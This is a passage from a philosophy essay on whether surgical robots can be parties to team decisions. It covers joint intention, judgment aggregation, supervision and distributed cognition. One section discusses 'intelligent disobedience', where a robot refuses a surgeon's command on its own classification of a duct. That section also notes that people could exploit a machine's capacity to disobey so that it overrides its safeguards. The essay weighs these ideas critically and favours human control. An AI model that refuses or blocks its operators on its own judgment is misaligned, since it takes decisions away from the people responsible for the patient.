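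That doesn't settle the matter, because Bratman offers his conditions as sufficient for acting together, not necessary. He accepts that other psychological mechanisms might also make it possible. A defender of robot partners could therefore argue that a machine doesn't need human intentions if it keeps track of the surgeon's aims, adjusts to her plans and helps when she struggles. Navab and Jiang propose a partner somewhat like this, which would infer the surgeon's intentions from her speech and gaze.

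Bratman's theory can't exclude such a machine, but it would require the machine to help its partners as well as do its own part. If two travellers share an intention to reach Boston, and one knows that the other needs help with the luggage, he has reason to help, because he intends for both of them to arrive. Similarly, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, partners ideally tell each other things that help with the other's role, and so reach a joint decision. A camera robot that keeps a perfect picture of the duct does its own part well, but it doesn't help the surgeon when her clip applier jams.

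### Owing it to each other

Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, thinks an account of acting together must also explain what the participants owe each other. Suppose José and Marta are walking to the bank together and José stops. Unlike a bystander, Marta is in a position to demand that he go on and to rebuke him. He needs her agreement to go home, unless they had an understanding that either could leave at will.

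Gilbert explains this by a joint commitment. Each person openly expresses readiness to endorse a goal "as a body" with the other, and both know they have done so. From then on, neither can cancel the commitment alone. The commitment doesn't depend on their private goals. Even if Marta secretly plans to start a quarrel halfway so that they never get to the bank, they are still jointly committed to going there. In *Walking Together* (1990), Gilbert had already rejected accounts based on shared personal goals because they fail to explain the right to rebuke.

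Bratman replies that such obligations are common but not necessary for acting together. Four musicians who had all read Ayn Rand and insisted that they owed each other nothing could still play a quartet. That seems right for quartets, but surgical teams are a poor test of the dispute because their members have professional and contractual obligations to each other and to the patient, whichever philosopher is right.

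Gilbert's account also explains how one person can make a team's decision. In what she calls the non-basic case, people commit themselves beforehand to whatever a particular member decides, within certain limits. A nurse and an anaesthetist who join an operation accept that the surgeon's choice of where to cut is the team's choice. When the surgeon decides to clip the duct, the team has decided to clip it, even if nobody else spoke. But a nurse who accepts the surgeon's authority over the duct hasn't agreed to let her close the wound with a swab missing.

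On this account, a robot hardly qualifies as a party to a team decision, because it and the surgical team have no obligations to each other. A surgeon who walked out halfway through an operation would wrong her colleagues as well as the patient, and her colleagues could demand that she come back. If she switches off the robot halfway and finishes by hand, she may be making a mistake, but she doesn't need the robot's agreement and does not wrong it. The robot's "ready" message means that its instruments are attached and its self-test has passed, and is not a promise to the team. If the robot then stalls, any claim the team has is against the manufacturer or the hospital.

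Engineers could program a robot to announce commitments, keep them and protest when the surgeon departs from the agreed plan. This might be useful, and surgeons might come to take the protests seriously. But for Gilbert, Marta is entitled to make demands of José because she helped create the commitment that binds him. A surgeon who could turn off the robot's protests would not be bound in that way.

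### Three votes on a duct

A committee can reach a decision without anyone checking what its members intend, because it has a rule for counting their votes. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, study votes on connected questions, starting with a puzzle about courts. A defendant is liable for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. On a court of three judges, one majority may find that the contract was valid and a different majority that he broke it, while only one judge believes both and finds him liable.

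The same can happen in gallbladder surgery. Suppose a team clips a duct only if it is the right one (P) and its tissue is sound enough to hold a clip (Q). The surgeon, the assistant and the robot's software each answer yes or no.

| | P: right duct? | Q: will the tissue hold? | Clip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assistant | Yes | No | No |
| Robot | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

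Each individual row is consistent, but the majority row is inconsistent because the three, as a group, accept both conditions for clipping and still refuse to clip.

Without the robot, the surgeon and the assistant agree on P but are tied on Q, and so on whether to clip. The robot breaks the tie under both voting rules, but the same judgements from it lead to opposite outcomes. If the team votes on the two conditions and acts on the result, the robot's yes on Q breaks the tie, and the team clips a tube that the robot classified as the wrong one. If the team votes only on whether to clip, the robot's no breaks the tie, and the team leaves the tube alone.

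List and Pettit prove that changing how votes are counted can't remove the problem. They ask for a procedure that works for every combination of rational individual judgements, gives every member equal weight, and decides each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question. The group's judgements must also be complete and consistent, and must include whatever follows from them. No procedure meets all these requirements, so a group has to relax at least one. The options they describe correspond to recognisable ways of running an operation.

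The simplest solution is to stop giving everyone equal weight. If the surgeon alone decides, her judgements become the team's, and the team clips. The robot and the assistant are then only advisers. They might change her mind, but their judgements don't otherwise count. List and Pettit add that a group can limit such authority to breaking deadlocks and can allow appeals against it, which is closer to how a good operating room works.

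A team can also use a different rule for each question. Cutting the wrong duct is much worse than placing a clip that slips, so the team might let any member block the clip by voting no on P, but settle Q by majority. The robot's no on P would then stop the surgeon and the assistant even though both think they have the right duct. Nurses have a similar power to stop the surgeon from closing the wound when the swab count is wrong.

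Alternatively, the team can accept that it will sometimes have no view. With three propositions to vote on (P, Q and whether to clip), requiring more than two-thirds support for each guarantees that the group won't contradict itself. In a team of three, that means unanimity, and these three members don't all agree on any of the propositions. List and Pettit warn that a group with such a rule would usually be unable to get anything done. This is less of a drawback when the team is unsure about a duct, because it can keep dissecting or take an X-ray, but the rule is a bad one if the patient is bleeding.

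Finally, the team can discuss the decision. If the assistant re-examines the tissue and decides that it will hold, majorities accept P, Q and clipping, and the contradiction disappears. But the robot's answer on the duct is still no, and the team has outvoted it without finding out whether it was right.

Whether a robot shares a decision depends on the team's rule for making decisions as well as on the robot's software. An identical robot could be an adviser in one hospital, have the casting vote in another and hold a veto in a third, and a hospital could change the rule without changing the robot.

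Surgical teams rarely vote, but they still have a rule for making decisions, which becomes visible when members disagree. If the clip applier won't close until the software recognises the duct, the software has a veto, even if the manual calls it "decision support". The software's warning is only advice if the surgeon can dismiss it with a tap.

A better objection is that a rule can give weight to anything. If the hospital gave the third vote to a coin, the coin would break ties just as effectively, but nobody would call it a party to the decision. A vote has to express a judgement about this patient. Software that classifies the tube from the picture does better than a coin, but people partly determine its vote. List and Pettit treat judgements as all or nothing, whereas classification software commonly produces a probability, and someone must choose the cut-off for a yes. If the software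 puts the chance that the tube is the cystic duct at 85 per cent, its vote is yes with a cut-off of 80 per cent and no with a cut-off of 90 per cent. The engineer who set the cut-off has therefore helped to decide the vote without seeing the patient.

List and Pettit give another example that should make hospitals wary of counting votes. Three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that the purchase is justified only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so two of the three accept each condition, but all three oppose the purchase. If they vote on the conditions separately, they buy the device anyway. A surgical team that voted this way on three conditions could clip a duct that none of its members would have clipped. This is a good reason to give one person the final say,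 whether or not the team includes a robot.

### Is the team itself an agent?

In the later *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List argues that some organised groups are agents in their own right. He defines an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals, and can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in light of what it represents. He thinks companies, courts and states qualify because social scientists can't explain the behaviour of these groups without treating them as agents. Cooperation alone doesn't make a group an agent. When villagers work together to provide something they all need, the agents are still the individual villagers.

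A surgical team is a doubtful example of a group agent. It exists for a few hours, its members have sometimes never met before, and their roles explain nearly everything it does. The hospital is a stronger candidate because its policies and committees outlast any of its staff. If the hospital is an agent, it may be the one that decided to give the software a veto.

SRT-H meets List's three conditions in a modest way, because it represents the tissue, has a task and moves its instruments to complete it. List also suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence, running on people instead of electronics. But an agent can work inside a larger one without having a say in its decisions. List separates those who knowingly act for a group, authorise its acts or design it from those who only contribute causally, perhaps without realising it, and a robot that clips on command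 contributes a great deal in this second way.

### Robots under supervision

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) reaches a similar position by considering the ethics of self-driving cars and military robots. He agrees with those who call such machines agents but denies that they act on their own. A self-driving car pursues a goal, follows traffic rules and defers to someone who can stop it or change its software. It is not a *responsible* agent, which would have to understand criticism of its conduct and be able to defend or change that conduct in response.

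Nyholm considers the car's action collaborative because someone else starts and supervises it. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting on her own. But if a parent tells her to rake the leaves and makes sure she does it properly, the two are collaborating, even though she does most of the work. Similarly, if an adult supervises a child with a gun in a bank robbery, the adult is responsible for the robbery. By this reasoning, SRT-H collaborated with the researchers who set its task, watched it and were in charge, even though it did nearly all of the work.

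Nyholm would identify the person responsible by asking who can stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it and who understands roughly how it works. In an operating room these may be different people, so a robot can be under human supervision without any one person supervising it well. For example, the surgeon can stop the robot, but it learned how to pull on tissue from whoever gave the demonstrations, the scrub nurse has the best view of its arms, and an engineer in another city understands the software.

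Supervision may also not be enough for collaboration. A dog that searches luggage for drugs pursues a goal, follows rules and stops on command under a police officer's supervision, but the officer is using the dog, and nobody thinks it is a party to the arrest. Similarly, a self-driving car only has to drive to an address. It doesn't have to intend that it and its passenger get home together, as Bratman's first condition would require, and it has no obligations to the passenger in Gilbert's sense. On this view, a surgeon uses a robot as an instrument that is also a simple agent, and her responsibility comes from the ordinary duties of people who use dangerous things.

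Nyholm could answer that he only needs the robot not to be acting alone. That is enough to support his main claim that people usually remain responsible, which proponents of the instrument view also accept. But "collaboration" in this weak sense doesn't support the idea that the robot shares in decisions. Richter and Schwabe (2025) similarly broaden the word "team", arguing that AI can count as a team member although it lacks a human-like shared understanding. A hospital may have practical reasons to call the robot a team member, for instance so that the team discusses the robot's job in its briefing before the operation, but this doesn't give the robot a part in decisions.

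Nyholm's analysis also depends on people being able to control the machine, at least indirectly, and he accepts that it doesn't apply where they have lost control. Ficuciello and colleagues imagine an emergency robot that could treat a burst aneurysm without the surgeon being able to block it. Nyholm would presumably say that its designers still control it indirectly, because they could update it. But an update would help only later patients, and nobody would be supervising the decision during the current operation.

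### If the whole system decides

Theories of distributed cognition start with the whole system rather than its individual members. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how a crew navigated a US Navy ship close to land. Sailors on either side of the ship took bearings on landmarks, another wrote them down, and another drew them as lines on a chart, which crossed at the ship's position, so nobody did the whole calculation. When the main compass failed, the crew had to do extra arithmetic under pressure. After a few dozen attempts, they had settled into an efficient way of dividing the work that none of them had planned. Hutchins concluded that the whole system of people and instruments was doing the thinking.

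In much of surgery, people and machines together produce results that neither could produce alone. When TruDi shows that an instrument is clear of an artery, the finding depends on the scan, the tracking equipment and whoever aligned the two at the start. Kropp and Renner argue similarly that in automated healthcare, a robot can act only because people deploy and maintain it, and those people in turn depend on the robot and the infrastructure around it. In their view, agency emerges from the connections between the people, the robot and the infrastructure.

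This describes well how a team comes to know things, but finding a ship's position is different from deciding where it should go. On Hutchins's ship, the crew worked out where they were and an officer gave the order to turn. In the example of the duct, the distributed system might supply the answers to P and Q without settling who may act on them. Sometimes the decision follows so directly from the answers that separating the two seems artificial, as when the screen shows the tip well away from the artery. But when the answers conflict, as they do in the table, the surgeon has to make a separate decision, and those are the cases in which it matters who decides.

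*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025), a philosophy paper, goes further than Hutchins needs to. It argues that people and machines can form a genuine collective agent without shared consciousness, provided that their goals align, their abilities complement each other and they interact in a stable way. The paper also addresses "cognitive bloat", the objection that once instruments count as part of the thinker, there is no obvious place to stop. If the navigation screen helps to decide, perhaps so do the scanner, the hospital's network and the textbook from which the surgeon learned anatomy. The requirement of stable interaction would exclude the textbook. A navigation screen that she uses every day would probably qualify, if a screen can have goals at all.

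Even if the objection fails and the whole system does decide, the robot would be a part of what decides, which is not the same as being a party to the decision. A nerve cell in the surgeon's brain contributes to her choice, but she doesn't share the choice with it. The scrub nurse is part of the system too, but she can also judge that the system is about to make a mistake and say so.

### Saying no

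That ability to object may be what separates a party from a component. A team learns little from the agreement of a person or program that could not have disagreed. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 views of the duct are inadequate, and that the software approves 90 of these and 891 of the 900 adequate ones. About 9 per cent of the 981 views it approves are inadequate, compared with 10 per cent of all views, so its approval gives the team almost no information.

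Stopping isn't always objecting, however. The rabbit robot in Seoul stopped when its arm reached a safety limit, much as a fuse blows, and the stop expressed no view about the operation. To dissent, a machine would have to connect the instruction with what the instruction is for. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that engineers should build machines that can do this. Her model is the guide dog, which learns to refuse a command to cross the road when a car is coming. With the roboticist Peter Stone, she had earlier divided the task into five steps, which would look like this over a gallbladder:

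1. The robot has a standing goal, such as leaving the main bile duct intact.
2. It works out what the surgeon wants now, which is to clip this tube.
3. It infers her plan, which is to cut the tube once the clips are on.
4. It checks whether the plan fits the standing goal, and finds that the tube may be the main duct.
5. It responds by asking her, by proposing an X-ray or, if necessary, by refusing to close the clip.

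SRT-H, which has no instruction for questioning whether a tube is the duct, doesn't get past the second step.

One of Mirsky's examples shows how hard the third step is. A human operator is stitching with a surgical robot when the robot detects unexpected bleeding and pauses. Pausing could protect the patient, but if the operator is stitching to stop the bleeding, it is the worst moment to pause. The robot would have to recognize why the operator is stitching. Mirsky acknowledges that disobedience is riskier in surgery than in driving or flying. Surgeons pursue goals within goals, often without clear rules, and the results can come late. A bile leak may take days to show, so neither the robot nor the surgeon would learn at the time whether a refusal was right. Mirsky notes that designers in such fields tend to err on the side of compliance.

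Some critics say that a machine can't really disobey, because its developers programmed the refusal. Mirsky answers that it disobeys the user, not the developers. This is true, and it matters to the surgeon, who gets a refusal she didn't ask for, but it leaves open whether the refusal is the robot's or the engineer's. A refusal to exceed a preset force is the engineer's, but when the robot refuses because it has classified this patient's tube as the main duct, the objection is closer to being its own.

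Mirsky wants human designers to keep ultimate control, including over the thresholds at which a surgical robot may act by itself in an emergency. She would start with settings in which the machine and its human teammates share objectives. She also warns that people could exploit a machine's capacity to disobey to make it override its own safeguards, and that people can lose trust in a machine when its refusal contradicts their intuition, even if the refusal was right.

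A hospital could make a robot's objection force a delay, which is stronger than a warning the surgeon can dismiss but weaker than a veto. If the software classified the tube as the main duct, the team would have to take an X-ray or call a colleague before the surgeon decided whether to clip it. The robot would then have a say in when the team decides but not in what it does, roughly like a circulating nurse who reports a missing swab. The rule would need an exception for sudden bleeding, and the software would have to be right often enough that surgeons didn't look for ways around the rule.

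### Answering for the result

It is less clear that a party to a decision must also be able to answer for it. A ten-year-old can have a real vote on where the family goes on holiday without being fully responsible for the choice. But surgical colleagues need more from each other than votes. When an anaesthetist agrees to another half hour of surgery, the surgeon relies on him to have considered the patient's heart and to speak up if things change, and she can ask him afterwards why he agreed.

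According to List, an agent fit for responsibility must be able to judge right and wrong and act on those judgements, have access to the information they require, and have control over its choice. He sees no reason in principle why a machine could not meet these conditions, and notes that some companies already do without being human. He looks for agents that are "conversable", Pettit's word for agents that others can challenge with reasons and get reasons back from. Until machines reach that point, he would allow them to make high-stakes decisions only if a legal representative takes responsibility or the owner or operator is strictly liable.

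Adding a robot to a surgical team doesn't make the rest of the team less able to answer for its decisions. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* argues that a company such as Boeing understands moral matters through its human members, and that it would not automatically lose that understanding if some of its members were AI agents. The same could be true of a surgical team, as long as the people in it still understood the choice well enough to defend it. A surgeon who approved placing a clip because the software had always been right before could not defend that choice.

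Nyholm wrote in 2017 that an automated car cannot discuss the reasons for its actions. Language models now discuss reasons fluently, and engineers could connect one to a surgical robot. The robot might then tell surgeons reviewing a bad outcome that fat had hidden the junction of the ducts. But if one network moved the instruments and another produced the explanation, the surgeons would need evidence that the explanation described what had caused the movement. They would also want to know whether what they told the robot would change how it acted next time. They could expect a human assistant who had made the same mistake to look harder at the next duct, but the robot might need a software update, which the manufacturer would have to write and test and the hospital would have to agree to install.
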